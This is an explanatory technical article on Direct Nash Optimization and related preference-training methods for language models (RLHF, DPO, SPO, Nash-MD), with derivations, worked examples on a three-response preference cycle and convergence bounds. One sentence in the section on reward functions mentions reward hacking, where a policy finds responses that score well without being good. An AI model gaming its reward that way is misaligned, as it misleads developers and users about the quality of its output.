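# Direct Nash Optimization: training a language model on preferences with repeated contrastive updates

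## Why train on preferences without a reward score

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. It is a method for post-training, when developers turn a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant that follows instructions. Corby Rosset, Ching-An Cheng and four colleagues at Microsoft Research published it in April 2024. The model in training writes several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4, a stronger model, judges them alongside an answer of its own. An update then makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable, and the cycle repeats with new answers from the updated model. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) reports that this training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on a standard benchmark from 7% to 33%. Another group later re-implemented the method in *Aligning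 Language Models with General Preferences* (2026).

Most methods for training on preferences assume that every answer has a score and that people tend to prefer the answer with the higher score. DNO drops that assumption and takes its goal from game theory. It aims for a model whose answers win at least half of all comparisons with those of any other model.

### Training with a reward score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that has already been trained on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model is called a policy and written π(y|x), the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Annotators mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. The annotator is now often another language model.

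To train on the marked pairs, developers first fit a reward function, usually a second neural network, that assigns a number r(x, y) to any response. They then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce responses with high numbers.

To fit the numbers to the marked pairs, the developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons:

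P(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. Annotators prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. Fitting the reward function means finding the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable.

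The reinforcement learning step then maximises the average reward minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reference policy π_ref is the fine-tuned model from which training started, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to π_ref because the reward function was trained on responses similar to that model's, and its scores become unreliable for very different responses. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto one high-scoring answer. Developers usually carry out this step with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes a lot of compute because they have to train more than one network and draw new samples from the policy throughout the run.

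In 2023 a group at Stanford found a way to merge the two steps. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the known solution of the penalised problem. For a given reward function, the best policy is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

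Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it runs over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing but the policy and its reference. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is

L = − average of log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

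Each fraction in the loss measures how much more probable a response is under the current policy than under the frozen reference policy. The loss falls when that ratio grows for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The update gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. The reference policy serves the purpose of the KL penalty, which enters the loss only implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. If the original fine-tuned model is not available, the method substitutes a model trained on the preferred responses alone.

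DPO needs no separate reward network, reinforcement learning or sampling during training. But it still has an implicit reward score, β log(π/π_ref), and its derivation holds only if the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators' preferences.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A reward function cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. If a majority prefers response a to b, b to c, and c to a for the same prompt, the function would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. Replacing Bradley-Terry with another formula does not help as long as the response the majority prefers must get the higher score.

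Such a circle can arise even when every annotator is consistent. If a third of them rank the responses a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b, then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says the decisive disadvantage of score-based models is that they impose a consistent order, which real feedback may lack.

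A Bradley-Terry model fit to this population, with equally many comparisons of each pair, gives all three responses the same score. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although two thirds of the annotators prefer one response to the other. Small differences in group size cause a further problem. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) works through a similar case with three types of people in almost equal shares. A slight change in those shares can change which response scores highest, and a policy that maximises reward then produces only that response.

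A policy that mixes its answers avoids this. In the circle, such a policy gives the three responses with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c. If we assume for simplicity that each win is certain and count a tie between identical answers as half a win, a rival who always answers a wins with probability ½ + ½(p_b − p_c). This is at most one half only if p_b ≤ p_c. For rivals who always answer b or c, the conditions are p_c ≤ p_a and p_a ≤ p_b. All three conditions hold only when the probabilities are equal, so the only policy that no rival can beat gives each response one third of the time. A policy that always answers a loses every comparison with one that always answers c.

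The general version of this is a two-player game. It uses a general preference function P(y ≻ y′ | x), which gives the probability that y wins against y′ for any two responses and may contain circles. Each player picks a policy. For each prompt both policies produce a response, and the first player's payoff is the probability that the first response wins:

P(π ≻ π′) = average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over prompts x, with y from π and y′ from π′

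The second player receives one minus that. The minimax winner is the policy that maximises its payoff against the worst opponent it could meet:

π_Nash = argmax over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

Because the two players' positions are symmetric, the value of the game is one half, so the minimax winner wins at least half the time against every competing policy. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium, so the minimax winner is also called the Nash policy, though some authors call it the von Neumann winner. It always exists if the set of policies allows mixing, whereas a single best response may not. If a reward function does explain all the preferences, the minimax winner is also the best policy for that reward.

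### How likely the circles are

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that, when there are no ties, a reward function can reproduce the majority preferences among a set of responses if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also drew random mixes of people holding the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the mixes produced a cycle.

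The probability of a cycle rises quickly with the number of responses. For n responses ranked independently by at least three annotators, it is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Liu and colleagues prove this first for annotators who pick any ranking with equal probability, and then for the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and those with greater weight tend to rank higher. The Luce result requires the weights to stay within fixed bounds.

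These theorems are about models of annotators, and their assumptions make disagreement more likely. Bounded weights mean that no response is overwhelmingly better than the rest, whereas on many real prompts one answer is right and others are wrong. A cycle among some responses also need not affect which answer is best. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with a probability between 51% and 53%, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth. They also show that such an outright winner becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows, but only slowly. With three annotators, its probability shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n.

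Caution is also needed with DNO because the paradox requires several annotators who disagree. DNO uses a single model that grades responses in points, and preferences based on one set of grades cannot form a cycle. General preferences are the strongest theoretical reason to train without a reward score, but perhaps not the reason the method works in practice.

Reward functions have another weakness, even when preferences contain no cycles. A score reflects how a response compares with others in the training data, so scores go out of date when the policy starts producing different responses. Rosset and colleagues mention this problem alongside reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that score well without being good. Munos and colleagues point out that a preference function takes both responses as input, so with unlimited data it does not depend on which policy produced them. The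 advantage is smaller with a finite dataset.

### Two earlier algorithms

DNO builds most directly on Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), from Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The usual way to solve a two-player game is to train two policies against each other, which is unstable and means keeping both in memory. Swamy and colleagues proved that one is enough: in a symmetric game, two players who start equal and follow the same rule stay equal. SPO repeats two steps. It scores each response by its win rate against the current policy π_t, and then makes the responses with high win rates more probable:

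r_t(x, y) = average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over y′ from π_t

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(r_t(x, y)/η)

The win-rate reward r_t lies between 0 and 1, and the KL coefficient η controls how far the policy moves in one step. Each response still gets a number, but that number changes with the policy. If the policy in the cycle above gives response a too often, the win rate of c goes up and the next policy shifts towards c. The policies can oscillate around the equilibrium without settling, so the guarantee covers their average. Swamy and colleagues first tried SPO on a small problem with three cyclic options, where they could calculate the minimax winner. SPO found it almost exactly, while a baseline with a learned reward model typically ended up near a single option. They then gave a simulated walking robot cyclic preferences about where to end up. They could not compute the exact minimax winner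 there, but on average the robot behaved as expected from the symmetry of the preferences. In other simulated control tasks they flipped some of the preference labels at random, and the baseline did noticeably better in some of those tasks. They left language models to later work.

Nash-MD, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, adds to the game a penalty of weight τ for moving away from the reference policy. At each step the current policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference, in proportion to π_t^(1−τ/η) · π_ref^(τ/η), and the update starts from that blend. The pull towards a fixed point damps the oscillation, so the last policy converges and the earlier ones need not be kept. After T steps with suitable step sizes, its KL distance from the equilibrium of the penalised game is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)), a bound that loosens as τ gets smaller. The proof also treats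 the policy as a table with a separate probability for each response, unlike a real language model. Munos and colleagues tried a neural-network version on text summarisation, with a large language model as judge. The version with a light pull towards the reference (an exponent of 0.125) won about 60% of comparisons with an RLHF baseline, while plain self-play won about 49%. They warned against reading this as a ranking of methods, since the two sides relied on different learned models and they had not tuned the settings carefully.

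Rosset and colleagues accepted the goal of this work but objected that its algorithms are hard to run. In both algorithms the reward depends on the policy, so the training target changes whenever the policy does. A faithful implementation needs updates on two timescales, with the policy, the reward and usually a baseline (an estimate that reduces noise in the gradient) all changing during training. This makes tuning delicate and training unstable, and it requires many samples. SPO's guarantee is also awkward to use, because a developer would have to deploy the average of all past policies.

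### When the model writes its own training data

Methods for training on preferences differ partly in where the training responses come from. Offline methods, including DPO in its original form, use a fixed dataset and never sample from the model during training. Purely on-policy methods sample from the latest policy, update it immediately on those samples, and sample again. Rosset and colleagues put SPO and Nash-MD in this group. DNO uses an intermediate approach called batched on-policy learning. The current policy answers a whole dataset of prompts, training makes up to several passes over the results, and the new policy then produces the next batch. The reward stays fixed during each round, which lets DNO replace reinforcement learning with a contrastive loss much like DPO's.

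The paper acknowledges that the label is loose, because the data also include responses from a stronger model, although most samples come from the policy itself. Rosset (2024), in a short talk also titled *Direct Nash Optimization*, gives a practical reason to use fresh samples. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model good behaviour to imitate but does not target the model's own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues had already suggested something similar. They proved that ordinary DPO can miss the minimax winner, but added that repeated DPO might reach it on average if developers collected each batch of preferences from the current policy and refreshed often enough.

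### The two benchmarks

Nearly all the evidence about DNO comes from two tests in which a language model acts as judge. In one of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares the tested model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a reference model, GPT-4-Turbo in the DNO experiments, and picks the better response to each prompt. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the length-controlled (LC) win rate. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), a logistic regression separates the effect of length from that of quality, and the LC win rate is its prediction for two responses of equal length. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.93 to 0.98.

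MT-Bench is smaller and tests conversation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced it with 80 multi-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 grades the response at each turn from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's, and the score is the average over all turns (*GATEAU*, 2024).

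## Deriving the contrastive loss from the ideal policy update

Each DNO iteration starts from the current policy π_t and defines an ideal next policy, one that beats π_t as often as possible without moving far from it. Computing that policy directly is infeasible for a language model because its formula sums over every possible response. Rosset and colleagues therefore derive a loss that uses two responses at a time and is minimized by the ideal policy. The derivation applies to the theoretical algorithm, DNO, which assumes exact knowledge of the general preference function. The algorithm they ran, DNO-Prct, only approximates DNO.

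### The ideal next policy

The derivation begins with SPO's win-rate reward r_t(x, y), the probability that y beats a random response from π_t. The average of r_t over the policy's own responses is one half, since two responses drawn from the same policy are equally likely to win.

The three-response cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, makes a convenient example. As before, every win is certain and a tie counts as half a win. Suppose the current policy gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The rewards are then

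r_t(a) = 0.5 · ½ + 0.3 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.55

r_t(b) = 0.5 · 0 + 0.3 · ½ + 0.2 · 1 = 0.35

r_t(c) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 + 0.2 · ½ = 0.60

Response c has the highest reward because it beats a, the policy's most common answer. Response b has the lowest, even though it beats c every time, because the policy rarely answers c.

A policy that simply maximised the win rate would now always answer c. The best reply to that is always b, then always a, and the sequence never ends. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, which derives a close relative of DNO, reject this greedy rule as unstable because the next policy may land far from the current one. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for the distance it moves:

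ℓ_t(π) = P(π ≻ π_t) − η · KL(π ‖ π_t)

Here P(π ≻ π_t) is the win rate of a candidate policy π against the current one, and the KL divergence is an average over prompts. The policy that maximises ℓ_t is the soft policy iteration target:

π\*_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(r_t(x, y)/η) / Z_t(x)

Z_t(x) = sum over all responses y of π_t(y|x) · exp(r_t(x, y)/η)

The sum Z_t(x), known as the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Rosset and colleagues state that this policy is the maximiser, and a few lines of algebra confirm it. For a single prompt, the win rate of π against π_t is the average of r_t over the responses of π. Solving the formula for the target for the reward gives

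r_t(x, y) = η log [π\*_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] + η log Z_t(x)

Putting this into ℓ_t makes π_t cancel, and what remains is

ℓ_t(π) = η log Z_t(x) − η · KL(π ‖ π\*_{t+1})

ℓ_t is largest when π equals the target, because η log Z_t(x) does not depend on π and a KL divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise.

In the example, let η be 0.5. The exponential factors for a, b and c are e^1.1 = 3.004, e^0.7 = 2.014 and e^1.2 = 3.320. Multiplying them by the current probabilities gives 1.502, 0.604 and 0.664, which add up to Z_t = 2.770. Dividing by Z_t gives the new policy, about (0.542, 0.218, 0.240). The probabilities of a and c, whose rewards are above one half, go up, and the probability of b goes down. The new policy beats the old one 51.8% of the time and its penalty is 0.009, so ℓ_t is 0.509. Keeping the old policy would score 0.500. Always answering c would win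 60% of comparisons but score −0.205, because that policy is so far from π_t.

With η = 0.05 the new policy would be about (0.477, 0.005, 0.518), and with η = 5 it would be (0.505, 0.291, 0.204), hardly different from the old one. The names for η are confusing. Rosset and colleagues call η the learning rate, although a larger η means a smaller step. Zhang and colleagues use the same formula but call 1/η the learning rate. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026), η multiplies the reward and so has the opposite meaning. The name that best describes η's role in DNO is KL coefficient, from *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*.

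### Why PPO-style training is awkward here

The obvious way to reach the target is to push the policy towards it. According to Rosset and colleagues, PPO does essentially this in RLHF, by minimising the KL divergence from the policy in training to the target. By the identity above, that is the same as maximising

average of [ r_t(x, y) − η log (π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) ] over y from π

This is the penalised objective of RLHF, with π_t as the reference policy and η in place of β. The Z_t(x) term drops out because it does not affect which policy is best.

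The difficulty is that the average is over responses y from π, the policy being trained, which changes with every update. Responses from a few updates ago give the average for an earlier policy, so the trainer has to keep generating new ones.

Dropping Z_t(x) also makes the gradient estimates noisier. PPO-style methods estimate the gradient from sampled responses, and the number in the square brackets sets how strongly a sample raises its own probability. At the start of a round π equals π_t, so the logarithm is zero and the brackets contain just the rewards 0.55, 0.35 and 0.60. All of these are positive, so a sample of b raises the probability of b, the worst of the three responses. This error disappears only in an average over many samples. Subtracting a baseline, here the policy's average reward of 0.5, gives 0.05, −0.15 and 0.10, so even a single sample of b lowers its probability.

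The noise persists even at the target, where the bracketed term equals η log Z_t(x) for every response (0.509 in the example). The average update there is zero, but each sample still moves the policy. Subtracting the exact value of η log Z_t(x) would remove this noise, but nobody can compute it, so developers estimate a baseline, which again takes samples from the current policy.

### The internal reward

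Rosset and colleagues avoid sampling from the changing policy by turning the problem around. They ask which reward function would make a given policy π the exact soft policy iteration target, and fit that function to r_t. They trace the idea to DPO and to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. The function is the internal reward of π:

r_{π,t}(x, y) = η log [π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] + η log Z_t(x)

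If r_{π,t} replaces r_t in the formula for the target, the product π_t · exp(r_{π,t}/η) equals π · Z_t, and dividing by Z_t gives π, as the definition requires. Every candidate policy therefore has an internal reward, and the ideal next policy is the one whose internal reward equals r_t for every response.

Rosset and colleagues' 2024 paper mistakenly prints the last term as η Z_t(x), without the logarithm, both here and in its derivation of the PPO objective. The correct term is η log Z_t(x), as in the 2026 re-implementation. In the example, the ideal policy's internal reward for response a is 0.5 · log(0.542/0.5) + 0.5 · log 2.770 = 0.041 + 0.509 = 0.55, which matches r_t(a). With the term as printed, it would be about 1.43, which is higher than any possible win rate. The error doesn't affect the method, because the term is the same for every response to a prompt and the next step removes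 it.

That step is to compare two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt. The gap between their internal rewards is

Δ_π = r_{π,t}(x, y₁) − r_{π,t}(x, y₂) = η log [π(y₁|x) / π_t(y₁|x)] − η log [π(y₂|x) / π_t(y₂|x)]

Both internal rewards contain η log Z_t(x), so the subtraction cancels it, as in the derivation of DPO. The remaining terms involve only the probabilities of the two responses under the model in training and a frozen copy of π_t. A language model assigns a probability to each token, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities and takes a single forward pass to compute.

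The other Nash methods use the same cancellation. The target in Zhang and colleagues has an extra term that pulls the policy towards the original fine-tuned model. It also has its own normalising sum, which they remove by taking the logarithm of the ratio between two responses' probabilities. Nan and colleagues define an error for each response, which equals minus the logarithm of the partition function at the ideal policy, and penalise the squared difference between the errors of two responses.

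### The cross-entropy loss

Training has to bring the internal gap Δ_π into line with the gap in win-rate rewards, r_t(x, y₁) − r_t(x, y₂). Rosset and colleagues first pass both gaps through the logistic function σ:

goal z = σ( r_t(x, y₁) − r_t(x, y₂) )

prediction ẑ = σ( Δ_π )

They then measure the mismatch with binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

ℓ = −z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ)

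The goal z is a soft target that can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary label is either 0 or 1. The logistic function also appears in the Bradley-Terry model, but using it here requires no assumption about how people choose. It converts reward gaps into values between 0 and 1 that the cross-entropy loss can handle. Because different gaps always give different values, matching ẑ to z is the same as matching the gaps.

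The slope of the loss with respect to Δ_π is ẑ − z. When the prediction is too low, training widens the gap, and when it is too high, training narrows it. The loss has a single minimum, at ẑ = z, where

η log [π(y₁|x) / π_t(y₁|x)] − η log [π(y₂|x) / π_t(y₂|x)] = r_t(x, y₁) − r_t(x, y₂)

If this equation holds for every pair of responses, then log(π/π_t) − r_t/η has the same value for every response, so π is proportional to π_t · exp(r_t/η). Probabilities add up to one, so the constant of proportionality is 1/Z_t(x), and π is the soft policy iteration target. The partition function Z_t(x) never has to be computed, because a language model's probabilities already add up to one.

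The new policy in the example, (0.542, 0.218, 0.240), should satisfy this equation. For responses a and b the win-rate rewards are 0.55 and 0.35, a gap of 0.20, so the soft target is σ(0.20) = 0.550. Under the new policy the log-ratio for a is log(0.542/0.5) = 0.081, and for b it is log(0.218/0.3) = −0.319. They differ by 0.400, and multiplying by η = 0.5 gives 0.20, the same as the reward gap. The other pairs match too:

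| Pair (y₁, y₂) | Reward gap | Soft target z | Log-ratio difference under the new policy | Difference times η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.20 | 0.550 | 0.400 | 0.20 |
| c, b | 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.500 | 0.25 |
| c, a | 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.100 | 0.05 |

The new policy can also be recovered from the pairwise ratios. The pair a, b gives π(a)/π(b) = (0.5/0.3) · e^0.4 = 2.486, and the pair c, b gives π(c)/π(b) = (0.2/0.3) · e^0.5 = 1.099. The three probabilities must add up to one, so π(b) = 1/(1 + 2.486 + 1.099) = 0.218. The loss therefore leads to the new policy without requiring Z_t.

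For the pair a, b, the loss is 0.693 at the old policy, where Δ_π is zero and ẑ is one half, and 0.688 at the new policy. If training pushed Δ_π up to 1, the loss would rise to 0.763. The minimum is shallow because the win rates are close together and the soft targets lie near one half. Each pair therefore gives a weak signal, and errors in the estimated win rates can easily outweigh it. If a trainer estimated a response's reward from five yes-or-no comparisons, the standard error could reach 0.22, about as large as the gaps in the table.

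### Which responses can serve as training pairs

The PPO objective is an average over responses sampled from the policy being trained. The cross-entropy loss gives each pair of responses its own target, and the ideal policy meets all of the targets at once, so sampling a pair more often increases its weight in the loss but does not move the minimum. Rosset and colleagues can therefore draw y₁ and y₂ from any two distributions, μ₁ and μ₂. These may be the current policy, an older one or a different model, so the training data can include responses from a stronger teacher.

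This freedom holds only if the policy can represent the target and the pairs cover the responses. If the policy cannot represent the target, no setting satisfies every pair, and how often each pair is sampled determines which errors matter most. If the trainer compared only a with b, the loss would fix their ratio at 2.486 but would not control how much probability a neural network gives c. The choice of μ₁ and μ₂ therefore affects how much data the method needs, which is the subject of the paper's error bound.

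The responses y₁ and y₂ need not come from π_t, but the opponents that define r_t must. For example, GPT-4 can write one response in a pair, but its reward is still its win rate against the student's current answers.

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach, which loses some of this freedom. Their algorithm, INPO, never estimates a win rate for a single response. It draws both responses from π_t, gets one judgement of which is better, and minimises a squared loss on that label. They prove that this loss differs from one with the exact win rates only by a constant. This holds because a response's wins and losses average to its win rate against π_t when its partner always comes from π_t.

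If the partner responses don't come from π_t, the labels no longer measure win rates against π_t. Suppose a trainer in the example drew a, b and c equally often and recorded only the winners. Each response would win exactly half its comparisons, and INPO's loss, without its separate pull towards the fine-tuned model, would leave the policy at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). DNO's loss with exact rewards would still move it to (0.542, 0.218, 0.240), because the soft targets already contain the win rates against π_t. DNO can therefore use responses from any source, but it needs those win rates as input.

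### How the loss relates to DPO

If the soft target is 1, the second term of the cross-entropy is zero and the loss becomes −log σ(Δ_π). This is DPO's loss, with y₁ as the preferred response, η in place of β, and the current policy π_t in place of the fixed reference model. A developer with working DPO code can use this loss by updating the reference model to the current policy at each iteration.

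The two losses still behave differently. With a target of 1, the slope ẑ − 1 is always negative, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between a and b widens and never reaches a minimum. The gap would grow for as long as training ran, whereas the soft target stops it at 0.20. The reduction is also never exact with the rewards as DNO defines them, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. A gap therefore cannot exceed 1, and the soft target is at most σ(1), about 0.73, as noted in the 2026 re-implementation. DNO-Prct uses the DPO form anyway, with a rescaling and a filter on the training pairs to justify it.

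DPO also has a soft target, in effect. If annotators judge the same pair many times and prefer y₁ in 55% of cases, averaging the DPO loss over their labels gives a cross-entropy with a target of 0.55, the probability that y₁ beats y₂ head to head. DNO's target depends on how well each response does against π_t, so in a cycle the two methods can favour different responses. Response b beats c every time, so DPO's target for the pair b, c is 1, while DNO's is σ(0.35 − 0.60) = 0.438, which favours c.

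DPO's targets also contradict one another over the whole cycle, for the same reason that no reward function can fit the cycle. DNO's targets are consistent because each is the difference between two of the same three numbers.

Rosset and colleagues add that the KL penalty has the same formula in DNO as in PPO and DPO, but a different origin. In DNO it comes from online learning, the theory of making repeated decisions against a changing opponent, where it keeps successive policies close together. In PPO and DPO they trace it to a penalty meant to ensure that a policy improves at each update.

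### Algorithm 1

The full theoretical procedure, Algorithm 1 of the 2024 paper, takes a preference function P, a KL coefficient η, a number of iterations T and a distribution of prompts. It runs as follows:

1. Start with a policy π₁ that gives every possible response the same probability.
2. In iteration t, compute the win-rate reward r_t(x, y) for every prompt and every response.
3. Draw prompts, and for each one draw y₁ from μ₁ and y₂ from μ₂. Let π_{t+1} be the policy with the lowest average cross-entropy loss on these pairs.
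4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until iteration T is complete, then return the uniform mixture of π₁ to π_T, which answers each prompt with one of these policies picked at random.

Step 3 is an ordinary regression problem, which needs neither a baseline nor new samples during training. The other steps work in a mathematical proof but are impractical for a language model, because nobody can compute a reward for every possible response and a model that gives all strings equal probability would write gibberish.

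Rosset and colleagues also describe a version for the penalised game of Munos and colleagues, in which a blend of π_t and the fine-tuned model replaces π_t in the log-ratios. The blend's normalising sum again cancels between two responses, so the loss needs only the unnormalised product. For the last policy to converge, the trainer must compare responses with samples from the blend, which is harder than sampling from a single model. Rosset and colleagues suggest mixing the two models' probabilities token by token, as Munos and colleagues proposed.

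## What the proofs guarantee and what they assume

Three results support DNO, the theoretical algorithm. With exact updates, each policy beats the one before it. The uniform mixture of all the policies converges to the Nash policy. With enough data, the policy learned in one round comes close to the soft policy iteration target. None of these implies that the last policy of a run is close to the Nash policy. The results also don't carry over to DNO-Prct, as *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* notes.

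### Each policy beats the previous one

The improvement bound follows from the objective ℓ_t, the win rate against π_t minus the KL penalty. Keeping the current policy scores exactly ½, so the target π\*_{t+1}, which maximises ℓ_t, scores at least ½. Moving the penalty to the other side gives

P(π\*_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ ½ + η · KL(π\*_{t+1} ‖ π_t)

In the worked update, η is 0.5 and the KL divergence is 0.018, so the bound is 0.509. The actual win rate was 0.518, a gain about twice as large as the guaranteed one. Replacing r_t by η log(π\*_{t+1}/π_t) + η log Z_t in the win rate explains the difference, because it gives an exact formula:

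P(π\*_{t+1} ≻ π_t) = ½ + η · KL(π\*_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + η · KL(π_t ‖ π\*_{t+1})

The bound leaves out the last term, which is about as large as the one before it when the step is small. The gain is zero only if the update changes nothing, which happens when every response has the same win rate against π_t. In that case, no response beats π_t more than half the time, so π_t is already a Nash policy.

Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement and regard it as an advantage of batched updates, since the single gradient step of a purely on-policy method may leave the policy far from the target. But the bound compares only consecutive policies, on the training prompts and under the training preference function. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* points out that it does not imply that benchmark scores rise at every iteration or that the student overtakes a fixed teacher.

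### Winning every round while moving away from equilibrium

In the three-response cycle, the Nash policy gives each response one third of the time. Its KL divergence from the old policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is 0.070, and from the new policy (0.542, 0.218, 0.240) it is 0.089. The new policy beats the old one but is further from the equilibrium.

The same substitution as before, now averaged over the responses of the Nash policy, shows why:

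KL(π_Nash ‖ π\*_{t+1}) − KL(π_Nash ‖ π_t) = KL(π_t ‖ π\*_{t+1}) − (1/η) · [P(π_Nash ≻ π_t) − ½]

The first term on the right moves the policy away from the equilibrium. The second moves it back, in proportion to the margin by which the Nash policy beats the current one. In the cycle that margin is always zero, because a policy that mixes the three answers equally wins exactly half its comparisons with any opponent. Every update therefore increases the distance from the equilibrium, here by 0.019. The margin is also zero, and the distance also grows, for any equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability.

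Repeating the exact update with η = 0.5 gives the following sequence. The last column is the win rate of the best possible opponent, which is 0.5 at the equilibrium.

| Policy | Probabilities of a, b, c | KL from equilibrium | Win rate against previous policy | Win rate against π₁ | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.070 | – | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| π₂ | 0.542, 0.218, 0.240 | 0.089 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.662 |
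| π₃ | 0.519, 0.157, 0.324 | 0.112 | 0.523 | 0.535 | 0.681 |
| π₅ | 0.295, 0.123, 0.582 | 0.187 | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.644 |
| π₇ | 0.104, 0.246, 0.650 | 0.268 | 0.540 | 0.533 | 0.773 |
| π₉ | 0.053, 0.594, 0.353 | 0.401 | 0.576 | 0.449 | 0.650 |
| Mixture of π₁ to π₉ | 0.298, 0.258, 0.444 | 0.027 | – | 0.521 | 0.573 |

Each policy beats the one before it, by a growing margin towards the end, but π₉ loses to π₁ because π₉ mostly answers b and π₁ mostly answers a. So preferences between policies can be cyclic, just as preferences between responses can.

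Game theorists know this behaviour well. Soft policy iteration is the multiplicative weights update, a standard method for learning to play repeated games. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, review why it spirals outward in two-player zero-sum games. When the equilibrium mixes all the options, the KL divergence from it would stay constant in continuous time and the players would circle forever, but updates in discrete steps never lower it. The policies drift towards the boundary, where some options have almost no probability. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, remark that researchers usually describe this family of algorithms as converging to Nash equilibria, although they diverge from them. Random sampling does not change this. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in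 Zero-Sum Games* (2021), the realised play concentrates around deterministic strategies, whereas the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors plays all three moves equally often.

The policy is more likely to approach equilibrium if one response beats all the others, because the Nash policy then always gives that response and usually beats the current policy by a clear margin. By a standard inequality for bounded rewards, the push away from equilibrium is at most 1/(8η²), so the policy moves closer whenever the Nash policy's win rate exceeds one half by more than 1/(8η). That threshold is 0.25 for η = 0.5 and 0.025 for η = 5. Small steps (large η) are therefore safe here, whereas in a full cycle they only slow the drift away from equilibrium.

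### The average converges, but nobody deploys it

The convergence result for DNO comes from SPO and concerns the average policy, which is the mixture of all the policies the algorithm used. Swamy and colleagues prove it using regret, the total amount by which the best fixed policy, chosen with hindsight, would have outperformed those policies. If the regret after T iterations is Reg(T), the average policy is within 2·Reg(T)/T of a minimax winner, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. For convergence, the algorithm must be no-regret, meaning that Reg(T)/T goes to zero.

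For soft policy iteration the bound can be worked out from the distance formula above, with any rival policy π in place of the Nash policy. Adding the formula up over T iterations cancels all the intermediate distances and leaves

P(π ≻ mixture) − ½ ≤ η · KL(π ‖ π₁)/T + 1/(8η)

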